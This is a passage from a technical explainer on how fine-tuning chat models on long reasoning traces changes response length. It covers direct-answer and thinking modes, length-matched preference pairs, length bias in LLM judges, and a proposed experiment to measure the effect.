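| 60% full traces, random | 730 (34.1%) | 1,683 (35.3%) | 7,140 (37.5%) |
| 36% full traces, hard questions | 799 (34.5%) | 2,033 (35.1%) | 7,562 (38.9%) |

The student trained only on full traces had no training examples of the direct-answer instruction and largely failed to follow it. In the last row, Li and colleagues kept the trace only for hard questions, again those on which R1 and the Llama chat model disagreed, and kept only R1's final answer for the rest. This shortened the direct response to 799 tokens, 84% fewer than with full traces, and lowered the score by 1.8 points.

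The choice of which questions keep their traces also seems to matter. The difficulty-based mixture has slightly fewer full traces than the random 40% mixture, but it scored 2.7 points higher when answering directly and 2.2 points higher when forced to think. The first gap is nearly four times its sampling error and the second is more than twice its sampling error, though each student was trained only once.

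Giving a short, direct answer loses more accuracy on GPQA Diamond than it would in most chats. Writing 5,000 tokens of working may help a student model reach the right option on a GPQA Diamond question, but it usually wouldn't help with a unit conversion.

Li and colleagues also cut the maximum length of the training examples from 16,384 to 8,192 tokens. A student trained only on full traces then averaged 372 tokens when told to answer directly and 440 when free to choose. Its accuracy fell to 32.1% and 32.5%, respectively. The 440-token average suggests that it usually skipped the trace when free to choose.

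This is one of the few tests of a length limit that include output with thinking off, but the size of the change is puzzling because a limit that only removed the longest examples would still leave thousands of tokens of reasoning in many of the others. In the s1 experiment, by contrast, truncating examples made the student write more. A developer would need to repeat the test and check how often the student starts a reasoning trace before relying on a lower limit to shorten chat responses.

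### Keeping the modes apart

A developer can give thinking and direct answering different cues, so that the model learns a separate length for each. *Ministral 3* places a special system prompt (an instruction at the start of the conversation) before its long reasoning examples and takes its short examples from its general training mix. Qwen3 models also have a thinking mode that users can turn on or off.

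A switch controls whether the model opens a trace, but it doesn't guarantee short answers, because the model can still write its working in the visible answer. Later training can also make the modes less distinct, as gpt-oss-20b's lengthened low-effort responses suggest. A developer who adds reasoning traces to a model with a switch should therefore include examples of every mode and measure each one afterwards.

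Preference training offers another chance to limit visible answers. If the chosen responses are usually longer than the rejected ones, the model may learn that length itself is desirable. The developer can keep only pairs of similar length, for example those with

$$\big|\,|a_{\text{chosen}}| - |a_{\text{rejected}}|\,\big| \le d$$

where $|a|$ is the length of the visible answer and $d$ is a limit such as 100 tokens. This reduces the reward for padding without always favouring the shorter answer. It doesn't limit the trace, and it may remove useful pairs in which the better answer needed more detail. None of the experiments above measures how well it works after SFT on long traces.

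### Scores can hide the cost

Better scores on general tasks don't show that responses have stayed short. *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) found that training a 14-billion-parameter chat model on long traces improved its scores on most general-purpose benchmarks. Average response length fell slightly during SFT, but this compares successive stages of the reasoning training. It doesn't show whether the model wrote more than the original chat model, so it doesn't necessarily contradict the growth in *Anti-Length Shift*. The comparison also leaves out incomplete answers, which are the most likely to be very long.

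Chat benchmarks often ask a judge, usually another language model, to choose between two responses. If the judge favours long answers, the extra length can look like higher quality. Suppose a response would win with probability $q$ if both answers had the same length, and the judge's preference for length multiplies the odds of winning by a power of the length ratio:

$$\frac{P(\text{win})}{1-P(\text{win})} = \frac{q}{1-q}\left(\frac{|a_1|}{|a_2|}\right)^{\beta}$$

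Here $|a_1|$ and $|a_2|$ are the lengths of the visible answers, and $\beta$ is the strength of the preference. With $\beta = 0.5$, an answer that is equally good but twice as long wins 59% of the time. An answer that would win 45% of comparisons at equal length wins 54% at twice the length.

Correcting for the length of the visible answer doesn't account for the length of the trace, which judges normally don't see. A model that generates 5,000 thinking tokens before replying to a greeting can therefore get the same score as one that replies at once. A chat evaluation needs to report the number of thinking tokens as well as the win rate.

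### The missing experiment

A direct test would use a single teacher to generate many traces for each question in one set. The experimenter would drop any question with no correct trace below a token cap, so that all the training sets cover the same questions. The experimenter would then build four training sets by keeping, for each question, the shortest correct trace, the longest, a random one, or a random one below the cap. Finally, the experimenter would train four copies of the same chat model, one on each set, and leave a fifth copy unchanged.

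All five models would then go through the same chat training, with the same mixture of thinking and direct-answer examples. Before and after this training, the experimenter would test them on everyday prompts, such as factual questions, emails, translations and requests for advice. The tests would be run with thinking on and with thinking off, measuring the length of the visible answer in both modes and, separately, the length of the trace when thinking is on. The experimenter would also count how often responses reached the output limit, because a few responses that run to the limit can distort the average length, and would ask judges to rate quality without rewarding length.

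Testing before and after chat training would show how much of the original difference survives. If $L_{\text{long}}$ and $L_{\text{short}}$ are the average output lengths of the models trained on the longest and shortest traces, the surviving share is

$$s = \frac{\ln(L_{\text{long}}/L_{\text{short}})_{\text{after}}}{\ln(L_{\text{long}}/L_{\text{short}})_{\text{before}}}$$

For example, if the averages are 1,200 and 800 tokens before chat training and 440 and 400 afterwards, $s$ is 0.24, so about a quarter of the log difference remains. The experimenter would calculate $s$ separately for the trace, the visible answer and the answer with thinking off. The fifth model would show whether even the shortest traces made chat responses longer than chat training alone would.

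The test would need many responses. S1-short reduced output in mathematics by 5.8% compared with random selection, which is a difference of 0.06 in the logarithm of length. If the logarithms of chat lengths have a standard deviation of 0.75, as in the earlier calculations, an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small requires about

$$16 \times \frac{0.75^2}{0.06^2} = 2{,}500$$

responses per model, or five responses to each of 500 prompts. This covers only the randomness of individual responses, so the experimenter would also have to repeat the training several times for each rule.
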